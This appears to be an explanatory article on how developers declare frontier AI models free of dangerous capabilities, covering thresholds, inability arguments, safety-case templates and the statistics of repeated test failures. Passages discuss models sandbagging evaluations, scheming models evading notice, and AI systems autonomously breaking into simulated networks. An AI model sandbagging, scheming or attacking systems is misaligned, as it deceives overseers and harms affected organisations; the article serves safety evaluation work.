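# Sign-off and documentation standards for dangerous-capability evaluations

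## What a sign-off on dangerous capabilities is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. The developers of the most powerful models run these evaluations before release. Someone at the company then has to state what the results mean, and a responsible person or committee has to sign off, which means accepting that statement and letting the release go ahead. The statement is often a declaration of absence, a claim that the model lacks a certain ability or has not reached a certain level of it. Lawyers, doctors and auditors sign similar statements that they looked for something and did not find it.

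*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 primer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous only if it removes or weakens a real obstacle to harm, however impressive it is. Musheno pictures a ladder and a gate. The rungs are the skill, money, materials and access an actor already has, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. The same chatbot can therefore make a harm feasible for a well-equipped team while leaving a novice without a laboratory far from achieving it.

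An evaluator has to ask how much closer the model brings someone to causing harm, and the answer can depend on which part of the work the evaluator measures. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a real laboratory, which found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. An evaluator could tolerably summarize the second finding as "The model gives novices no serious help with viruses," but that would be a poor summary of the first.

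### Why developers set thresholds

A test score alone does not determine what a developer should do. A company that sets its limit after seeing the score will be tempted to set it high enough to pass. Developers therefore write down in advance their capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which their own policy calls for stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of the policies contained such thresholds. California law and the European Union's Code of Practice now call for them as well.

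OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds in each area of risk. At High, a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. At Critical, a model introduces a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Google DeepMind, as METR quotes it, defines its levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A capability threshold concerns what a model could do without its refusals and filters, so a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon can still exceed it.

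### From the test to the signature

OpenAI's biology tests on ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and runs code, show the steps between a test and a release. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a model report, the public document in which a developer describes its testing.

Evaluators start with a threat model, which sets out who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Here the worry was that a person with basic technical training could use the model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can run that as an experiment, so evaluators choose substitute tests. One of OpenAI's tests had 108 questions in which the model had to work out what to fix in published laboratory protocols with serious errors planted in them. Another tested tacit knowledge, which people tend to have only if they have tried a procedure.

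The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. OpenAI varied the prompts and the supporting software. It also trained a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, because refusals would hide any ability the model has.

The results were mixed. On the protocol questions, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 PhD scientists. On the tacit-knowledge questions, every model beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus answer (80%). Seven outside specialists each spent a few hours with the helpful-only version and judged that it would substantially help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could have delayed a semi-experienced person by months.

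Test scores alone don't show whether a model would seriously help a novice, so people have to interpret them. They must either argue from the model's failed tests that it lacks the ability (an inability argument) or concede that they cannot. The company can declare a conclusion only after this step, and someone then signs off under approval procedures that differ from firm to firm. OpenAI cautioned that its tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more.

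### Five statements that people run together

Model reports contain several kinds of conclusion, often a few lines apart.

| Statement | What it commits its author to | Is it a declaration of absence? |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not find it" | The tests took place as described, and the ability did not appear in them | No. It reports a search |
| "It is below the threshold" | The model lacks the ability at the stated level, for the people in the threat model and not only for the testers | Yes |
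| "We cannot rule it out" | The evidence does not show absence, and may not show presence either | No. The author declines to make one |
| "It has the capability, but safeguards block it" | The ability is there, and the safeguards hold against people who try to get round them | No. The negative claim is about what users can reach |
| "It adds little to what is already available" | A comparison with particular alternatives, which the author ought to name | Only if the threshold itself is a measure of added help |

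Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, has most of these in its executive summary. Anthropic treats the model as lacking the ability to help make novel chemical or biological weapons, which is a declaration of absence. On hacking, it writes, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." That sentence could be true after either a thorough or a careless search, so its value depends on how well Anthropic searched. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports a safeguard claim as well, that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have little reason to do this if Opus 5.5 were poor at hacking.

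Outside testing can make the distinction even less clear, because findings can be consistent with a declaration that nobody has checked. Anthropic declared that Opus 5.5 remains far from substituting for the company's research staff, and added that external testing was consistent with this. METR, one of the external testers, had ten business days of access and five tasks. METR (2026) stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

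"It adds little" is the least definite of the five claims because its meaning depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic often compares a new model with its own strongest one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and it reached much the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 a month later. The comparison is informative, but if Anthropic misjudged the stronger model, the mistake carries over to the new one.

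In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned that a company might hold back one model as too dangerous, then cite that model to show that a weaker one needs no extra precautions. He did not think Anthropic had done this, but he thought it was a pattern to watch for. OpenAI said one reason for caution about ChatGPT agent was that recent gains, each of which looked minor on its own, could together push a model past the threshold.

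### Most declarations now concern the next threshold up

A few years ago a developer could plausibly claim that its model gave no serious help with weapons. Developers of the leading models mostly can't claim that now, so they try to rule out a higher level of capability instead. For example, Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.1 has a section titled "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and Anthropic had already released the previous model, Opus 4, under ASL-3 safeguards.

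Opus 5.5 is the clearest recent case. Anthropic's current policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. As of September 2026, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its reasons are that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human expertise.

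That last phrase depends on how the company words the threshold, which had changed a few months before. According to Mowshowitz, the old version asked whether a model could significantly help people who want to make novel weapons, and the new one asks whether it could functionally replace world-leading specialists. He calls this a strictly harder line to cross. Anthropic's premise is that such specialists are the bottleneck. Mowshowitz replies that many lesser obstacles also stand in the way, and that a model that removes those would no longer meet the threshold. Whoever is right, a model can fall below a threshold because the company changed the threshold, and readers can't tell whether this happened unless the declaration gives the exact wording and version of the policy.

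On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. By 18 August, OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the definition. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did.

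The evidence changed in those three and a half weeks. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing exploits, but the benchmark used known flaws, and OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training. So it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Demonstrations like these can establish that a model has an ability, but no similar demonstration can establish that it lacks one.

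Astra's hacking ability reached Critical, the top level of OpenAI's scale, so OpenAI could not justify the release by showing that it fell below a higher threshold. The release instead depends on the claim that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which requires evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The outer layers of filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest, roughly one request in twelve.

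### When absence cannot be shown

In all of these cases, the developer applies the safeguards for the lower level only if the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer treats the capability as present and applies the stronger safeguards, just as it would if the evidence showed that the model was above the threshold.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records that the company could not rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons that ASL-3 was meant to guard against, and released it with ASL-3 safeguards. In July of that year, OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High in biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed that releasing it without such safeguards would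 still have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI then treated gpt-5-thinking the same way. It applied the same precaution to Astra during development. On 7 August, before it knew whether the model had dangerous capabilities, OpenAI paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

The case for the default is that wrongly treating a capability as absent does much more harm than wrongly treating it as present. The first mistake gives a dangerous tool to anyone who asks, while the second subjects some legitimate users to needless refusals and interruptions, which OpenAI warned Astra's users to expect. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), presented OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent as a practice for other developers to copy.

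The default takes effect only if the evaluators admit they are unsure, which is a weakness. Two teams could look at the same mixed scores, and one might write "we cannot rule it out" while the other writes "below the threshold". Only the first would have to add safeguards, and commercial pressure favours the second reading. The public also learns little about the model from a precautionary label, since "treated as High" covers both a model that plainly has the ability and one that may not.

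### A worked example: Model M

Suppose a developer is about to release Model M and declares that the model cannot carry out a complete intrusion into a small company's network without expert help. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can do this. Its testers built an imitation of such a network and told Model M to steal the customer records, and it failed on every attempt. An executive signed off, and Model M will be released without those safeguards. Model M is modest by the standards of late 2026 and far less capable than Astra.

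The test has a precedent in OpenAI's evaluation of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI built a simulated network modelled on a small online retailer, with a web server, a server for building software and a cloud store of sensitive data that the model had to steal. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each of three conditions. In the first, the model got only the goal and a login key. In the second, it also got a rough plan. In the third, it got part of the code for a solution. No model succeeded in the first two conditions. With the partial code, ChatGPT agent and the two older models tested with it succeeded most of the time.

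That pattern shows how much the meaning of Model M's declaration depends on its wording. "Complete" excludes partial success, such as ChatGPT agent finding two of the servers unaided before it got stuck. "A small company's network" covers many real networks, but the testers built only one. "Cannot" applies not only to the testers' attempts but also to those that strangers will make after release, with other tools and more patience. "Without expert help" could exclude only a skilled hacker at the keyboard, or also a script that such a hacker once posted online for anyone to download. If the script does not count as expert help, the result with partial code suggests that the declaration can be false even when a model fails every unaided test.

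## The argument from failed tests to a missing capability

Model M failed every time it tried to steal the records, and an executive concluded that it cannot break into a small company's network. Inferring a missing ability from failed tests is an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, because he has given up stealing, or because he is an infant who can't walk yet. The conclusion of an inability argument is that the model, like the infant, could do no serious harm, even if strangers had a copy with every restriction removed.

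The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. As AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making this argument, usually without spelling it out. It needs five premises:

1. Causing the harm requires certain abilities.
2. The test tasks stand in for those abilities and are no harder than the real thing.
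3. The model fails the tasks.
4. The testers drew out its best performance.
5. The model they tested is the one the developer releases, and later tools or training will not lift it over the threshold.

The argument is that a model able to cause the harm would have the necessary abilities, and a model with those abilities would pass fair and thorough tests. This model failed such tests, so it can't cause the harm. The argument also assumes that nothing that happens after release will change that. If any of these five premises is false, the failed tests don't support the declaration.

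### From the harm to the test

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the argument starts. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind argued a scheming model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. DeepMind then argued from tests that Gemini lacks at least one of these capabilities. That is enough to rule out severe harm from scheming if both are necessary, but if a model could cause such harm through stealth alone, a lack of situational awareness would not rule it out.

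The argument can fail if someone finds a route to the harm that the developer didn't list. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams, the people who play the attacker, will always miss some routes, but they argue that a red team only has to be about as good at finding them as the real attackers. Judging this requires working out who those attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they are.

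*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes saving effort by testing the easiest harmful acts, on the grounds that a model that can't help with a crude attack probably can't help with a sophisticated one. That inference is more reliable for people than for models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard, so the easiest attack for a person may not be the easiest for a model.

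The tasks must also be no harder than the real-world tasks they represent, because a model can fail a needlessly hard test and still be dangerous. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network focused on the systems that run industrial equipment. The model didn't finish, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the network.

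A human accomplice can cause a similar problem. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay, as a stand-in for whether it could support itself on the internet. A model might fail that test but still manage the rest if a person opened the account for it. The best response is to test the model and a person together, either by giving the model hints or by having volunteers attempt the task with its help.

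AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. But an easy test is the right kind for declaring a capability absent, since a model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a defended one.

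Even the premise that the model failed is open to dispute. A few failures can be bad luck, since a model that succeeds three times in ten will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The test may also contain errors, which is why Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to check the results. And pass-or-fail scoring hides partial success. In The Last Ones, another of AISI's simulations, a model attacks a corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 never reached the end, but it completed 16 steps on average. A tester who recorded only "zero completions" would be accurate but would omit that progress.

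The fourth premise is that the testers drew out the model's best performance. One objection is that models don't always perform as well as they can. Clymer and colleagues reply that testers can train the model on worked examples of the task and test it again. A model that still fails probably lacks the ability, unless it could have done the task in a way the examples didn't cover.

### The model tested and the model released

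In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI commented that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

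Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate on The Last Ones really doubled. The Cooling Tower result matters more to anyone who signs a declaration. In April it was accurate to report that Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but a declaration that it could not complete it would have been false a month later for a model with the same name.

A developer can deal with this problem by testing the exact version it plans to release, and testing again whenever it changes the model. It has less control over what other people do after release. They can write better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. They can also spend more on running the model. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt at its simulated networks. Results were still improving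 at that limit, and AISI expects them to keep improving beyond it. An attacker with a bigger budget might therefore do better than AISI's testers without altering the model.

One reply is to give the declaration an expiry date. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a case with a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training using over 10% of the computing used in the original training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case. Clymer and colleagues also propose that developers keep watching for advances and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous. This works only while the developer controls every copy. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep and modify a copy.

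### Why a wide margin helps

Testers can rarely prove that they thought of every route to a harm or used the best possible tools. But they can set the test threshold well below the level at which the model would be dangerous, so that moderate mistakes don't change the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues call the gap between the model's capability and that level a margin of safety. To measure it, they suggest testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of the whole task. They judge that GPT-2, an early and weak language model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they consider this much harder to claim about a model close to the dangerous level, where better scaffolding might be enough to make it dangerous.

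A margin is most useful against things testers cannot see. Goemans and colleagues rely on a margin in two such cases: attackers who keep their improvements secret, and governments that could train a model on private collections of software flaws. The Mythos Preview results show how a margin might have worked. If a developer worried about attacks on industrial systems had set its threshold at completing Cooling Tower, the April checkpoint would have passed as safe. The same checkpoint would have crossed a threshold set at completing The Last Ones even once.

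AISI advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and sandbagging matter more there. Two models can therefore both be "below the threshold" even though the evidence of inability is much stronger for one than for the other.

Setting a threshold low to leave a margin puts safeguards on some models that would have done no harm. The margin also shrinks as models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose danger begins with tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the developer sets its threshold at two hours. At that rate, successive models would cross the gap in a little over nine months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both beaten the trend.

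Model M's developer set no margin, because it tested the model on the full theft of the records, the same task it says the model cannot do. A more cautious developer might have set the threshold at an easier task, such as breaking into the first server unaided or stealing the records when given a rough plan.

### The 2024 cyber template

A safety case sets out an argument like this in writing, with its evidence, so that others can inspect it. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries already write them. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI published a safety case template that shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

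The template starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Some steps split a claim into parts, and others replace an untestable claim with a testable one. For example, "the model is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "the model fails this set of flaw-finding tasks". Each step needs a further claim to justify it, either that the parts cover the whole claim or that the tasks are representative. The template also records defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

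The broad claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split it into a claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and one about novel attacks, which don't resemble anything seen so far. Testers may be unable to foresee novel attacks, so the template relies on the developer's plans to monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters: the harm may come faster than the developer can respond, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

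For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. One example is a technical non-expert, perhaps a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The AI system gives this person "uplift" if it raises them to the level of someone more skilled, starting with an apprentice who has one to three years of experience in cybersecurity. One defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's risk models may omit them. Working with the national cybersecurity authorities may help.

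The developer then chooses the tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, which require finding a string of text hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. Each set has a pass mark, ideally based on how well real non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and that the scores may not capture what the model can do when it combines its skills.

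Finally, the developer runs the tests. The model may work alone, with hints from a human overseer, or as an assistant to volunteers. The developer reports the scores and argues that neither too little effort by the testers nor sandbagging by the model caused the tests to miss an ability.

The template assumes some claims without argument. One is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to miss an ability. Another is that only the choice of tasks and the pass marks matter in judging whether the tasks are adequate. Goemans and colleagues admit they don't know how to show that such lists are complete, and suggest this may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

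### Model M in the template

Here is how Model M's developer might fill in the template for one risk model, a non-expert who wants to rob a small company.

| Step | Claim | Evidence the developer could offer | Defeater it should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Stealing customer records takes the abilities on the developer's list | Advice from outside security specialists | An attacker might begin by tricking an employee, which the imitation network doesn't allow |
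| Task | The imitation network is no harder than a real one | Results from non-experts and apprentices on the same network | There is only one network, and a quirk in it might block a route that works elsewhere |
| Result | Model M never stole the records | Logs of every attempt, with an independent check | Model M may have got most of the way |
| Elicitation | The testers saw its best performance | A second test after training on worked examples | Attackers may have better data or tools |
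| Release | The released version will do no better | A test of the final version, and an expiry date | New scaffolding may appear next month |

Filling in the template would also make the developer define its terms. Goemans and colleagues require tests in a "realistic setting", with the tools and practical enhancements that real users would have, including internet access where relevant. By that definition, a hacking script that anyone can download arguably belongs in the test, and the developer would have to rerun the trial with one. The ability is also no longer hypothetical, since AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them.

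Even a well-supported case like this can leave a lot of doubt. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a fragment of the cyber template with just seven components and found that a developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each one to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If the components are independent and all have to be true, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A developer who was 95% sure of each component would be only about 70% sure of the conclusion.

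The same arithmetic applies to the five premises. If Model M's developer is 90% sure of each, and they are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five are true. The failed tests therefore give much weaker support than any single premise would suggest. The remaining 41% is not the chance that Model M is dangerous, because an argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might support it better than one long chain. They also found it hard to put credible numbers on the components.

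### What researchers have built on the template

Goemans and colleagues presented their template as a proof of concept, and parts of it are now dated. They wrote that the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag, and they regarded threats from AI systems acting on their own as speculative. Less than two years later, AISI observed Mythos Preview take over a simulated corporate network by itself.

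Other researchers have since extended the method. Barrett and colleagues added confidence estimates and recommended that people outside the company search for defeaters. DeepMind wrote its scheming case about a real model and published the tests behind it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its possible defeaters.

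Some later work uses "inability" loosely. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified", and supports it partly with training that makes the system refuse harmful requests. But refusal training is evidence about safeguards rather than capability, and someone who modifies the model may be able to undo it.

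*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because those systems will exceed the thresholds. In cybersecurity, testers already have few failures to use as evidence. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of self-contained hacking exercises. Developers will still need the same reasoning to show that safeguards work. A developer has its red team try to get past the safeguards and infers from the team's failures that other attackers would fail too. That inference again depends on whether the red team was good enough and whether attackers will improve.

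### The objection from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the practice. In the industries that developed the method, engineers start a safety case when they start on the system and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The paper compares this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the case. It also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company wanted to believe.

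Feakins and colleagues also find fault with the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks directly with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument to connect the two. Feakins and colleagues treat this as a mistake in how safety cases are constructed, but it also matters for the substance. Good monitoring might show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, but it gives no reason to think that the model can't carry one out.

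Another dispute is over "risk cases", documents arguing that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write one so that reviewers can weigh it against the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. The outside challengers Barrett and colleagues describe could serve much of the same purpose by attacking the safety case itself, without a second document.

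Defenders have a fair answer to part of the criticism. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document that developers should begin during design and update after release, though the critics, who acknowledge this passage, consider it too brief. AISI did not present the template as a complete safety case, and it noted that a full one would also cover areas such as the company's safety culture and staff training. Defenders could add that the comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Engineers decide what a wing will do, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it, so AI safety cases have to rely more on tests.

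Developers do choose what to train a model on, however, and here the critics' point bears directly on declarations of absence. Feakins and colleagues mention filtering weapons material out of the training data. A developer that can show it did this well has a reason, independent of the tests, to expect the model to fail them. Barrett and colleagues thought this kind of separate argument might raise confidence. Training records can also count against a declaration. If Model M had been trained on thousands of hacking exercises, its failure on every attempt would be surprising, and the developer ought to check the test before trusting the result.

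## What a run of failures proves statistically

Suppose Model M's testers let it try to steal the customer records 60 times, and it failed every time. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would also fail 60 times in a row more often than not. The failures put an easily calculated upper limit on Model M's success rate, but they don't show that the rate is zero.

Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the harder it becomes to put the failures down to luck. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

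(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 60 straight failures, the 95% upper limit on Model M's true success rate is 4.9%. If the rate were any higher, the chance of 60 straight failures would be less than 5%.

Above about 30 attempts, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or complications in their own series of operations.

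A limit of 4.9% per attempt still allows a high risk if an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, someone with 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.951⁵⁰).

The 92% assumes that the true rate is at the top of the range, so it is not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can cause problems when people use them in further calculations, and recommends working with the whole range of plausible rates. If Model M's testers had started by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the 60 failures would leave the attacker with a 45% chance. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption that gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%, the chance is 26%. Because the same data can produce all three figures, anyone who reports one has to state the assumption behind it.

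### How many failures are enough

The number depends on the success rate the developer wants to rule out. The last column of the table applies when the developer tests ten capabilities at once.

| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row, one capability | Failures in a row for each of ten capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

Whether any of these rates is safe depends on how often attackers can try. Suppose the developer wants an attacker with 50 attempts to have less than a 10% chance of ever succeeding. The success rate then has to be below about 0.21%, and the testers need 1,422 failures in a row to show this with 95% confidence. With the same 10% and 95% thresholds, testers need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker, however many the attacker gets.

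That is practical when each attempt is a short question, but much less so for a simulated network, where AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the same arithmetic to eight public sets of test questions. Seven were large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none could rule out 0.1%. No practical test could rule out the rarest harms. A model that produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 responses would still have about a 37% chance of producing none in 100,000 trials. Kaur thinks developers who suspect a harm is that rare should acknowledge this limit and say what other evidence they are relying on.

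### A formal test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats a declaration of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer chooses a threshold rate, p₀, assumes that the model's success rate is at least that high, and rejects the assumption only if the evidence is strong enough. The burden of proof therefore falls on the claim of absence, as it does under the precautionary default.

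A model can succeed occasionally and still pass the test if there are enough attempts. With a threshold of 5%, a model passes if it never succeeds in 59 attempts, succeeds at most once in 93, or succeeds at most twice in 124.

The longer versions are useful because the short one fails many models that are below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 attempts without a success. With 124 attempts and two successes allowed, its chance of passing is 87%. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Small samples are common. OpenAI's network test of ChatGPT agent had 30 trials in each condition, and even 30 failures would be consistent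 with a success rate of up to 9.5%.

Testers can use fewer attempts if they check the results as they go. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two candidate success rates after every attempt and stops once the results strongly favour one of them. They report that it uses up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. For example, suppose testers want to rule out a 5% success rate while giving a model with a true rate of 1% at least an 80% chance of passing. A fixed-length test needs 124 attempts to do this, whereas a sequential test can stop after about 68 straight failures.

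The testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that repeated looks at the data make a favourable result more likely to occur by chance. For example, testers might restart their count whenever Model M succeeds, blaming each success on a glitch, and stop when they reach 59 failures in a row. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would eventually pass, after about 390 attempts on average. The report would accurately list the 59 failures but omit the successes before them.

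A confidence sequence is a range for the success rate that is updated as results come in and stays valid however often the testers check it. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds such ranges for a fixed set of questions and uses earlier models' results to choose the questions that will narrow the range fastest.

Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. If a model sits exactly at the 5% threshold for ten capabilities, and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so the permitted error for each capability falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the required run of failures rises from 59 to 104. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover the Simes correction, a less strict alternative. The increase may be smaller in sequential testing.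 *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which tests many groups of people at once for signs of harm, found that the Bonferroni correction only modestly lengthened its tests.

The correction matters when the developer makes ten separate declarations and people rely on each of them. If the developer makes only one declaration, that all ten capabilities are below the threshold, and makes it only when the model fails all 59 attempts on every capability, then 59 attempts per capability are enough. For that declaration to be false, the model would have to fail all 59 attempts on a capability that is actually at or above the threshold, which happens at most 5% of the time.

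### Sixty attempts on six tasks

All these calculations assume independent attempts. Suppose instead that Model M's 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six versions of the theft, each version with a different starting point in the network. If Model M fails the first version because it never looks for a stored password, it will probably fail the other nine tries for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all ten tries at a version always have the same result, the testers have only six independent results, and six failures leave an upper limit of 39%.

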